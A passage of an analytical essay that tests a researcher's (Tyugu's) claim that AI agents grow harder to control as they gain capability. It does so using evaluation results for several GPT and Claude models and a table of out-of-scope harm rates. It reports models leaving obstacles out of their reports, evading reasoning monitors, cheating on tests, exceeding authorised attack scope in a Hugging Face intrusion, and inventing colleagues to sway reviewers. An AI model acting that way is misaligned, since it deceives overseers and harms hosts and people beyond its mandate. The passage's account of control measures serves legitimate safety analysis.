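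GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argued that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and tests to become more misleading.

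The expected-harm formula supports much the same conclusion without the forecast about tests that his argument depends on. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra did in 15 hours what took GPT-6 Astra 43. If it leaves its scope as often as GPT-6 Astra but harms hosts nearly three times as fast, its expected harm will be nearly three times as great unless people also notice and stop it sooner, which less complete reports make less likely.

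### What so few models can show

Among AISI's three models, each newer one completed more attacks. But three models can be ordered six ways, so this order would appear one time in six even if capability had nothing to do with the attack rate. The three also come from one company, which changed its training methods as well as its models' abilities between releases, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

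Models of the same generation offer a slightly better comparison, because their developer is more likely to have trained them in similar ways. OpenAI put three GPT-5.6 models through the office tasks. Their scores on a benchmark of professional medical questions serve here as a rough guide to capability:

| Model | Medical benchmark score | Unintended harm, per cent | With rules about when to ask, per cent |
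|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Within the GPT-5.6 generation, behaviour doesn't steadily improve or worsen with capability. Terra, the middle model in capability, did best in both columns. The biggest change comes with Astra, a new generation with new alignment training. This suggests that how often a model leaves its scope depends more on training than on capability, though four models and one kind of task aren't enough to be confident.

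Comparing companies' models doesn't answer the question either, because the ranking depends on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's study of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. But in the July runs on the live internet, Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope more often than Sol.

To test Tyugu's conclusion more fairly, researchers would train several models of different sizes in the same way and give them the same missions. They would count attempted out-of-scope attacks separately from completed ones, and record how long people took to notice and stop each one. They would also need tasks that even the weakest model could turn into an out-of-scope attack. Otherwise, that model might stay in scope only because it wasn't able to do anything else.

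### The effort that control takes

Tyugu wrote that control would become more difficult, not that it would fail. He could still be right if a developer keeps a more capable model within its limits but has to work much harder to do so.

OpenAI did much more to contain Astra than it had for Sol before the Hugging Face intrusion. It encrypted copies of the model and isolated them more strictly. It monitored every internal run in which the model used tools, with an alert system to call in people who could stop the work. It paused projects that didn't meet the new standard. It also monitored customers' use of Astra, which it said took significant computing power. When it resumed training its most capable models in the autumn, it cut off their internet access.

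By this measure, control became harder even though Astra passed most of OpenAI's tests more easily than Sol. But some of the effort was meant to stop people from stealing or misusing the model, and some would have been sensible for Sol too. An armed force can copy most of these measures on its own networks, but few on an enemy's.

### Software that understands the world in general

Tyugu didn't base his conclusion on general artificial intelligence. He mentioned the theory that programs able to learn without a teacher would rapidly gain knowledge and intelligence, but he didn't expect them to understand the world in general in the foreseeable future.

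Language models now have a good deal of that understanding, which weakens part of his argument. An agent misreads orders and situations because it knows too little. An agent that knows what a hospital does can infer that its commander wouldn't want one shut down, even if no rule mentions hospitals.

The same knowledge strengthens Tyugu's suggestion that agents be permitted to operate only on platforms they know. A narrow program might be of little use on other platforms anyway, but a general agent can work on systems its designers never considered. In AISI's simulation, Astra also tried to influence people by inventing colleagues and disputing accurate reviews, which requires some knowledge of how programmers decide whom to trust.

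An agent with general understanding may also read both its orders and its situation correctly and still exceed its orders, a danger nearly missing from Tyugu's list. Some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face knew that they were authorised to attack only the target server. Tyugu's "emotions", the priorities by which an agent decides what matters most, come closest to describing this danger, because those agents put finishing the task ahead of staying in scope. Better situation awareness, which he recommended in both papers, would not have changed those priorities.
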